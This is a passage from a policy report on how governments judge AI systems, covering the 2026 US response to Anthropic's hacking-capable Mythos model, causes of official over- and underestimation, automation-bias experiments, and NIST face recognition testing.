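Most importantly, forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day at thousands of places, and no developer can choose tomorrow's weather as the Georgetown team chose its sentences. ECMWF could run the new models beside the old one for months without putting anyone at risk. Courts can't check risk scores this way, because a judge who jails a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

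A weather service that compares AI models only by their verification scores can miss differences between them. ECMWF found that AIFS v2 represents the rise and fall of air much more realistically than the first version did, but this did not directly improve its scores.

Better measurement also can't explain the whole contrast. Forecasters needed only a fair test because, by 2022, there were machine-learned models good enough to win one. In 1970 there was no excellent translation program for the agencies to discover. Regular tests on a fixed set of documents would have shown them slow progress and a few good uses for rough translations, and might have helped them decide when to resume funding.

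## Why did the US government change its view of frontier AI in 2026?

In August 2025, two White House advisers said that predictions of imminent, world-changing AI had failed. Anthropic then built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at hacking, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. The advisers had mostly been talking about something other than hacking, so these events don't necessarily show that officials had underestimated AI and changed their minds because of Mythos.

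### What Sacks and Krishnan said

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". ("Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.)

Sacks was attacking the prediction that one company's model would suddenly take off, improving itself until it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) and left every competitor behind (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). He replied that the best models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept overtaking one another. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". But he added in the post, quoted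 in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was less careful. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

One product launch could not prove that AI progress was slowing. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 looked like a small step from its predecessor, though it was a large step from GPT-4. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* cited METR's time horizons at the time as evidence that AI was still advancing fast, and predicted that policymakers would wrongly conclude that a slowdown was coming.

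### Which decisions rested on a view of capability?

Most of the administration's main decisions on AI came before August 2025, so the two statements can't have caused them. The reasons for those decisions also had little to do with how capable AI was.

| Date | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Cancel President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety | Dislike of regulation |
| June 2025 | Rename the federal AI Safety Institute and narrow its work | Dislike of regulation |
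| July 2025 | Publish an AI Action Plan to speed up American AI | Competition with China |
| July 2025 | In the same plan, call for security tests of frontier models | Belief that models might soon be dangerous |
| December 2025 | Sign an order against state AI laws | Dislike of regulation and competition with China |
| March 2026 | Propose a legal framework that leaves companies largely free | Competition with China |

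Biden's order had required companies training the largest models to share some safety-test results with the government, according to Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* attributes the administration's resistance to regulation, including the March framework, to its wish to stay ahead of China.

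The clearest view of capability is in the Action Plan. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) quotes its warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks. The plan told the renamed centre to evaluate those risks with developers. Sacks was one of the plan's three authors, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He declared the doomers wrong 17 days after the plan was published.

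Lutnick had likewise told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The word "demonstrable" suggests he thought other risks, perhaps including loss of control over AI, were speculative.

The administration's two decisions after August fit the advisers' view that nothing drastic was about to happen. But it had opposed AI regulation since its first week and would probably have made both decisions anyway.

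### A model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The model had also written many exploits, meaning code or inputs that use a flaw to make a system do something its owner doesn't want. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

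Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 large organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws in their software before other developers built similar models.

Outside tests mattered because a company that calls its own product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its test results within days. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

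| Simulated network attack | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model | 16 | None |

The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

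### How the alarm spread

Anthropic had discussed the offensive and defensive abilities of its Mythos model with some officials before the public knew about it. A White House briefing helped to alarm Vice President JD Vance, who had warned a year earlier that overregulation could kill the AI industry. On a call with the heads of the largest AI companies, he said that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments weren't equipped to protect. These details come from a Wall Street Journal story that Sarkari Forms reposted as *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

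Reports differ on when Vance made the call. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, puts it a week before the announcement. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts it in April, after the model had shown what it could do. The reports also name different participants, so there may have been two calls. If the earlier date is right, private evidence persuaded Vance before the publicity began.

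On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks at short notice and urged them to protect their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) adds that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell had met the bankers and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out".

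The government was in court with Anthropic at the time over the military's use of Claude, so it is unlikely that officials were trying to do the company a favour. Ten days after the bank meeting, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive to discuss the model.

Sacks had left his White House post in late March but still advised the president. He said on his podcast that when Anthropic frightens people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic, but that this warning was "more on the real side". *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) also reports his reasoning that as models get better at writing code, they get better at finding bugs, and then at combining them into an attack. Anyone could have made this inference in August 2025, when models were already improving at code.

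### What officials argued about in May

By early May the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new models. Hassett said future models should be released only once "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett then said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should test models. Commerce's testing centre announced new agreements with developers, then took the web page down within days.

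The White House invited company heads to a signing ceremony on 21 May but cancelled it about three hours beforehand. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become, in practice, a mandatory licence. Trump told reporters he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

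Other explanations circulated as well:

- A source told Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that Trump "just hates regulation". Another questioned why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws.
- Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had helped to persuade the White House, though Musk publicly denied pressing for a delay.
- Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) heard that several company heads couldn't attend.

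None of these explanations involves a belief that the models were weak. Sacks himself argued that the United States had to strengthen its systems now because Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. By May both sides accepted that the threat was real but disagreed about whether the government should review American models because of it.

### What the order asks of companies

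Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under its review process, security agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency decides, and the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days. Developers and officials also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

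Developers can decline all of this. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, and public release could come later.

The unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The difference matters to anyone worried about China because Chinese models were about seven months behind, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI cited by GZERO Media. A 90-day wait would use up three of those months before an American company could sell its new model, while a 30-day wait would use up one. Either wait would delay sales more than research, though, since a developer can start on its next model while the government examines the current one.

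The order's other main provision is a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Agencies also had 30 days to start strengthening their own networks.

Commentators disagreed about how much the executive order changed federal policy. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls it a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that it broadly continues a federal approach built on voluntary tests and partnerships. Both readings are reasonable, because the administration had started to treat new models as a possible danger but still refused to make the order binding on developers.

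The order is also narrow because its test measures only hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Officials wrote a rule for the one dangerous ability they had seen demonstrated. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff, so a higher opinion of AI led to more use as well as more caution.

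### Had officials underestimated AI?

The British tests are an independent measurement, but it is harder to find a recorded belief that they contradict. Sacks's post in August 2025 was about take-off, monopoly and jobs, not hacking. Much of his argument still held after Mythos. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, said Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would match it within months.

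Part of the post did become outdated. Sacks had written that models "must be heavily prompted" and that people had to verify their output repeatedly to get anything valuable from them. Eight months later, a model was finding serious flaws almost unaided. He may have been right about the models he was using in 2025, but he treated the need for supervision as evidence for a lasting division of labour between people and AI.

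Krishnan's claim was broader and more confident. He had taken one disappointing launch as evidence about how soon AGI might arrive. Within a year, Mythos undercut that reasoning by coming in ahead of trend on the best available cybersecurity measures. It didn't directly refute his claim, because a model can be excellent at hacking without being AGI.

Officials may also have judged the models of 2025 correctly and changed their minds because a better model arrived. In that case they lacked a good forecast, though they could have made one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. An official who had extended the trend would have expected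 such a model around November 2026. Mythos would still have surprised that official in April, but some preparations would have already begun.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026. The federal testing centre had evaluated dozens of models by May. Yet the main civilian cybersecurity agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after the announcement, and an industry source complained to Axios about having to invent a process "on the fly". Officials had named the risk in July 2025 but then did too little about it, so the problem was more that they failed to prepare than that they believed AI couldn't hack.

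What persuades me most that beliefs about capability affected policy is hard to put down to anything else: the timing.

The administration disliked regulation and feared China just as much in April 2026 as in March, yet within weeks of the briefing it went from proposing to leave companies alone to drafting plans to review their models. Politics might explain the change instead, since voters were becoming more negative about AI and more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to make testing compulsory. But public opinion doesn't explain the urgent meeting with bankers on the day Anthropic announced the model.

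### Did the government then overreact?

Some officials and congressional aides were worried about Mythos, according to the Journal story on Sarkari Forms. Sacks complained that people were treating it like "some existential threat". He didn't think it was one, as long as companies used the new tools to strengthen their defences.

Epoch AI's review, published nine days after Trump signed the order, gives some support to both sides. It found a clear jump in the ability to write exploits. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos, but some of them used results from an early version of Mythos, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the best models.

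Mythos's practical benefit for finding software flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

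This result is weaker evidence that officials overreacted than it seems. If Mythos added little, it was because earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, so officials should have been worried sooner.

The case that the government overreacted also depends on how burdensome each response was. Warning the banks took an afternoon, and would have been sensible even if Anthropic had probably been exaggerating. The order's review is voluntary, and most of its defensive measures would also be useful against human hackers. The most burdensome step came later in June, when the government put export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI had judged Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a second leap in ability can't explain the tougher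 response, though the prospect of wider access might.

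## What causes officials to misjudge AI systems?

The officials who trusted Patriot, MiDAS and New York's chatbot had little in common, but they made their mistakes for several of the same reasons. Some officials saw a demonstration that the developers had arranged. Others relied on a single accuracy figure, on a seller who knew more than they did, or on a machine's success at a different task. Some judged what AI would later be able to do from what it could do at the time. Some had promised savings, and many assumed that a person would catch the machine's errors. An eighth cause, experts' confidence in their own judgement, mostly leads to underestimates.

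Researchers have mostly run experiments on people who receive a machine's advice, not on the officials who decide whether to buy the machine, so the evidence about buyers comes mainly from case histories.

### What a staged success leaves out

In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight at the AlphaDogfight Trials, organised by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers, points out that the program had the other aircraft's exact position, speed and direction throughout, and the pilot did not. It adds that displays in real combat sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies, or show aircraft that don't exist. The contest was good evidence that software can manoeuvre a fighter when it has perfect information about the battle, but it didn't test whether software can put that information together,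 which may be harder.

The 1954 translation demonstration had a similar gap because its developers had picked the sentences. Nobody had to cheat in either case, since anyone who stages a demonstration has to simplify something, and the audience often can't tell what was simplified.

It is harder to show that the dogfight changed an official's decision. The Air Force's planned spending on autonomous combat aircraft rises steeply from 2026 to 2029. In July 2024 it paused work on a new crewed fighter, partly because of the cost and partly, it said, because of "technology advances" in autonomous systems. It revived the fighter in March 2025. Browne and colleagues don't trace any of these decisions to the contest. The evidence is better for the 1954 demonstration, which Hutchins linked to sponsors' later generosity.

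### One figure for many conditions

An average accuracy score can lead buyers to overestimate or underestimate an AI system, depending on the conditions in which they use it. Maven's software averaged 60 percent. If, for example, a quarter of the test images came from bad weather, and the software identified 30 percent of objects in those, it must have identified 70 percent in good weather. A unit with bad weather half the time would then get only 50 percent, while a unit in a desert might get close to 70.

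In the documented cases, this mistake mostly led officials to overestimate AI systems, probably because people tend to measure a system where measuring is easy. The makers of COMPAS and ShotSpotter also knew more about their products than the buyers did.

General-purpose models widen this gap because an outside company trains them, and the agency may know little about the training. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, warn that agencies may be tempted to rely on the supplier's general benchmarks instead of testing a model on their own task. They don't measure how often this happens.

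### From one feat to general ability

IBM's Watson beat human champions on the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and many people predicted that it would transform medicine. Browne and colleagues write that IBM put more than $4 billion into its Watson health business, then sold it in 2022 for a fraction of that. The prediction would have been more reasonable about a person, because someone who wins quizzes can usually also read a letter, notice that two documents disagree and admit to being unsure, while a machine may be able to do none of these. Officials are not the only people who make this mistake, since IBM knew the technology well and was risking its own money.

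Fluent writing can lead officials to the same inference, since people who write clearly about tax law have usually studied it. Rystrøm and colleagues use New York's chatbot to illustrate the danger of assuming that a generally competent model will be competent at a particular administrative job. The city's failure to test the chatbot properly on city rules is consistent with that assumption. But officials in a hurry would have done the same, and the city never published what its officials expected.

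The word "AI" can also lead officials to treat very different systems as alike. Rystrøm and colleagues sorted systems into five types: rules that people write, learned formulas that experts can read, learned models that even experts can't read, general-purpose models, and agents that act on their own. They then examined 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025.

| Problem | Share of the 91 papers |
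|---|---|
| Too little detail to tell which type of system the paper studied | 55 percent |
| Used one type of system to justify the study, then studied another | 31 percent |
| Drew a conclusion broader than the system studied could support | 41 percent |

A single such claim was enough to count against a paper, so the 31 percent does not mean that nearly a third of the research is wrong. But the researchers may have missed some problems, because the second round of checking could only remove flags.

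An official who had learned from such work that "AI is a black box" would have misunderstood MiDAS, because the agency's own staff had written the system's rules. An official considering buying AI agents would have found little guidance, since none of the 91 papers had studied one in use. Rystrøm and colleagues did not test whether officials read these papers or absorb their claims through consultants and training courses, so the papers are only a possible source of officials' mistakes.

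### Judging the future by the present

Browne and colleagues warn the Air Force against optimism, but they base some of their pessimism on the products of their day. They describe the obstacles to autonomous air combat as "closer to insurmountable barriers than mere technical hurdles", citing self-driving cars that struggled with bad weather and left turns. Those failures were a good reason not to depend on autonomous fighters in 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about what will be possible in 2035. Weather scientists had reasoned similarly about neural networks, which outperformed their models within a few years.

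Another of their arguments should hold up better. An enemy hides its best tactics until a war starts, so developers can't collect training data on them beforehand. A more capable model would still lack that data, though it might cope better with surprises.

Officials also make the opposite error of assuming that a weak product will soon be a good one, as Mayor Adams did with New York's chatbot. A failure can then make people too sceptical. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that users disappointed by a technology are slow to trust it again, even as it improves. They didn't test this, but it matches what happened to machine translation in the United States after 1966.

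### Reasons to believe, and reasons to doubt

An official who has promised savings has a motive to believe the software works. This motive is the hardest cause to establish because, as with Robodebt, the official might go ahead without believing that it works. Browne and colleagues document growing budgets for autonomous aircraft but do not show that anyone's career or funding depended on optimism.

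Better evidence of wishful thinking would be an office that failed to use information it already held and could easily have checked, as happened in Michigan and Chicago. But officials might also have failed to use it because they were overworked or suspected they wouldn't like what it showed.

Incentives can also push officials towards doubt. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An official who buys a system that fails may face an inquiry. Rejecting a system that would have worked probably won't lead to one, so an official who doubts a system has less reason to check whether it works.

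### Who follows a machine's bad advice?

Many agencies have accepted an imperfect AI system because a person would check its output. The European Union's AI Act writes this kind of human check into law. According to *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025), the Act identifies automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, as a problem and addresses it through human oversight. But the human overseers are themselves prone to this bias, so the remedy depends on how well they resist it.

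Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided ten times whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each decision. In most rounds, the person then received advice that the experimenters said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

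With other traits held constant, people who were least familiar with AI had an estimated 19 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 29 percent for those with moderate familiarity and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

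The results show who follows AI advice more clearly than they show who trusts AI too much, because about half of the advice was correct and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve for factual knowledge of AI was similar, rising from 22 percent to 25 and then falling to 16. But only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the 16 percent figure for the most knowledgeable group is based on very few people.

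In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey of the public who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the researchers estimate that about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the comparison group followed it.

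The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 percent during practice against the public's 52 percent, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. West Point's training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that, because the academy also selects its students and the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure looks unreliable. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but their published total of 1,592 rounds is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. 702 people played five easy rounds each, and about 45 percent of rounds came with advice, which makes about 1,580. The published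 total therefore seems to include rounds in which people started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

The experimenters also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time in the first case and 4.6 percent in the second, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets couldn't have known that, and it is reasonable to trust a tested system more. But any seller can write "extensively tested" in a brochure, so a buyer needs to know who did the testing and what they found.

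### Why reviewers miss errors

Officials can't correct an AI system's mistake if they share it. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented crimes and asked which of two places they would guard to catch the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation at about 5.3 out of 7 when it matched ordinary police intuition, and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it didn't.

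Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already think. Officers did rate confirming advice higher, but the difference was small, and they rated even advice that contradicted them above the middle of the scale. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so nobody can tell which officers trusted the system too much.

In earlier experiments that Selten and colleagues cite, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. But they were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This selectivity is troubling because reviewers who judge this way would more readily let through the errors that a biased system is likely to make.

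Explaining how a system reached its output doesn't seem to stop officials from misjudging it. Explanations had no significant effect on the Dutch officers' trust. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, explanations that combined text and pictures increased retired police officers' trust without improving their decisions. If the system is poor, an explanation that has this effect makes officials overestimate it even more.

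Checking an AI system's output also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

People may supervise AI systems least carefully when the systems are reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a benefits system makes one mistake in 200 cases and a caseworker reviews 40 cases a day. The caseworker will see about one mistake a week among 199 correct decisions, so approving a decision quickly will almost always turn out to be right. If the agency estimates how many errors will get through by multiplying the system's error rate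 by the share of errors an alert person would miss, its estimate will be far too low.

Working conditions also affect how much people rely on AI systems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies that found complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. This may partly explain why Patriot crews, who had seconds to decide, deferred to the computer, while American judges often overrode their risk scores.

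Judges have other weaknesses as reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026) lists studies of anchoring, a pull towards the first number a person sees, and of confirmation bias in jurors and professional judges. A judge who sees a score before reading the file may not be able to form an independent opinion.

### When experts trust themselves more

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on the same kind of advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Researchers asked to guess the outcome had predicted the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

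Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on an algorithm less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. This helps explain why judges who overrode a bail algorithm mostly did worse than the algorithm, and perhaps why weather scientists were slow to take neural networks seriously. Ministers naturally ask the experts in an existing method whether a machine could replace it, because those experts know the most about the task, but they may also be the most likely to underestimate the machine.

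### Which causes lead to which mistakes?

Officials mainly overestimate AI systems when they watch staged demonstrations, know less than the sellers, generalize from one feat or trust in human reviewers. Experts' confidence in themselves mainly leads to underestimates. Three other causes can lead to either mistake. A single accuracy figure can mislead in either direction depending on the test conditions, a forecast based on the present product depending on how fast the technology improves, and an official's incentives depending on which mistake would hurt the official more.

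The table lists the two causes that best fit the evidence for each of the main cases. Most cases had more than two causes, and the order of the two listed is a matter of judgement. "Unclear" means that the case is missing either evidence of what officials believed or an independent measurement to compare that belief with.

| Case | Main cause | Second cause | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 1954 | Demonstration | One feat | Overestimate |
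| Translation, 1966 | Present product | Demonstration | Underestimate |
| Patriot, 1991 | Single figure | Incentives | Overestimate |
| Patriot, 2003 | Human reviewer | One feat | Overestimate |
| Lavender | Single figure | Human reviewer | Unclear |
| COMPAS | Seller's knowledge | Single figure | Overestimate |
| Bail scores | Expert confidence | Incentives | Mixed |
| MiDAS | Incentives | Human reviewer | Overestimate |
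| Robodebt | Incentives | None clear | Unclear |
| ShotSpotter | Seller's knowledge | Single figure | Unclear |
| Copilot trials | Single figure | None clear | Unclear |
| New York chatbot | Fluency | Present product | Overestimate |
| Veterans' contracts | Fluency | Human reviewer | Overestimate |
| Court orders | Human reviewer | Fluency | Overestimate |
| Weather models | Present product | Expert confidence | Underestimate |
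| Frontier AI, 2025 | Present product | Incentives | Partly underestimate |

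## Which tests and briefings corrected mistaken beliefs?

To correct a mistaken belief, someone has to discover that a system is better or worse than officials thought, and someone with authority has to act on it. The second step can take longer than the first. Chicago's inspector general published the gunshot detector's poor results in 2021, but the city kept the detector for three more years. A fair way to compare remedies is therefore by whether and how soon each one changed a decision.

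Independent tests of competing products have the longest record, and face recognition is the best example.

### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity score is above a threshold. Verification compares two photographs, such as one taken of a traveller and the one in their passport, while identification compares one photograph with a database. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

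NIST, the US standards agency, has tested facial recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their algorithms as sealed programs, and NIST runs them all on the same photographs, taken from government files that developers can't see. It sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same rate of false positives, then compares how many true matches each one misses. Developers therefore can't prepare for the test photographs or choose a threshold that makes their results look better.

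Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, says no single percentage can express the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). One reason is the size of the database. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. That error rate is excellent for a passport gate, which compares one pair at a time. But a search through 1.6 million police mugshots makes 1.6 million comparisons, so it would produce 1.6 false matches on average. If the comparisons were independent, a person who isn't in the database would have about an 80 percent chance of matching somebody, so searches need a much stricter threshold than gates do.

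NIST reported that face recognition algorithms became 20 times better at finding a matching photograph in a database between 2014 and 2018. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that from 2020 to 2025 the best error rate fell by a factor of three for verification and five for mugshot searches. When searching 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm in the 2025 results missed about one true match in 2,000 and named a wrong person in about one search in 300.

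Accuracy has continued to improve since then, though unevenly. In July 2025 the American company Paravision said that the new version of its software made 67 percent fewer errors than the old one when searching with photographs taken in profile, but only 7 percent fewer when comparing border photographs with kiosk photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reports these figures and adds that NIST then closed its tests until September to install new computers and datasets. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said that its latest entry made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching border photographs to visa photographs. This is the company's own summary of NIST's results, and the company chose which result to advertise.

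Regular testing protects buyers against outdated beliefs, whether too optimistic or too pessimistic. An official who had last checked in 2013 would have badly underestimated the algorithms of 2018, and NIST's published results made that mistake easy to correct. American agencies had no similar regular testing for machine translation after 1966.

### What the 2019 study found about race, sex and age

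An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured these differences for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100.

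With good photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and more common among children and the elderly than among other adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Grother suggested that more diverse training data might therefore help, although NIST did not investigate causes. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

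Agencies usually set one threshold for everybody, so people in some groups face a much higher risk of a false match. In March 2025, the top algorithm's false positive rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* pairs strangers of the same sex, age group and region, who tend to look more alike than two people picked at random and so are harder to tell apart. The most extreme ratios between groups are also the least certain, because NIST has fewer photographs of small groups and some photographs are labelled with the wrong name.

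The rate for West Africans, averaged over the ten best algorithms, was still about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the racial difference is closer to 1.5 times in practice. He has a commercial interest in a smaller figure, but he may also have seen data from real use that NIST hasn't. Since 2018, these differences have shrunk in some developers' algorithms and grown in others.

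### Why wrongful arrests still followed

Police often use face recognition in a way that makes the false positive rate irrelevant. Grother and colleagues explain that in an investigation the operator can set the threshold to zero, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50. If the culprit isn't in the database, the software returns 50 innocent people. A detective then has to decide whether any of them is the culprit.

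Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after facial recognition software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. In another case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. This count is not an error rate, because New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests in five years with help from the software, and nobody knows how many wrongful arrests went undocumented.

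Better algorithms would not have prevented all of these arrests. When the culprit is missing from the database, a better algorithm may find a closer lookalike. A witness who then picks that person from a photo lineup adds little evidence, because the software selected the person for looking like the culprit. Useful corroboration must come from something other than the face, such as phone records or fingerprints.

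NIST's results also don't apply to such pictures. Its 2019 study included no images from video surveillance, and NIST tests algorithms, not the finished products that police buy. Even a moderate drop in image quality leads to more missed matches. According to the Federation, the best mugshot algorithm in March 2026 missed about one match in 500 with mugshots but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk pictures with visa photographs. A detective who had read only the mugshot results would not have learned how well the algorithm worked on poorer pictures.

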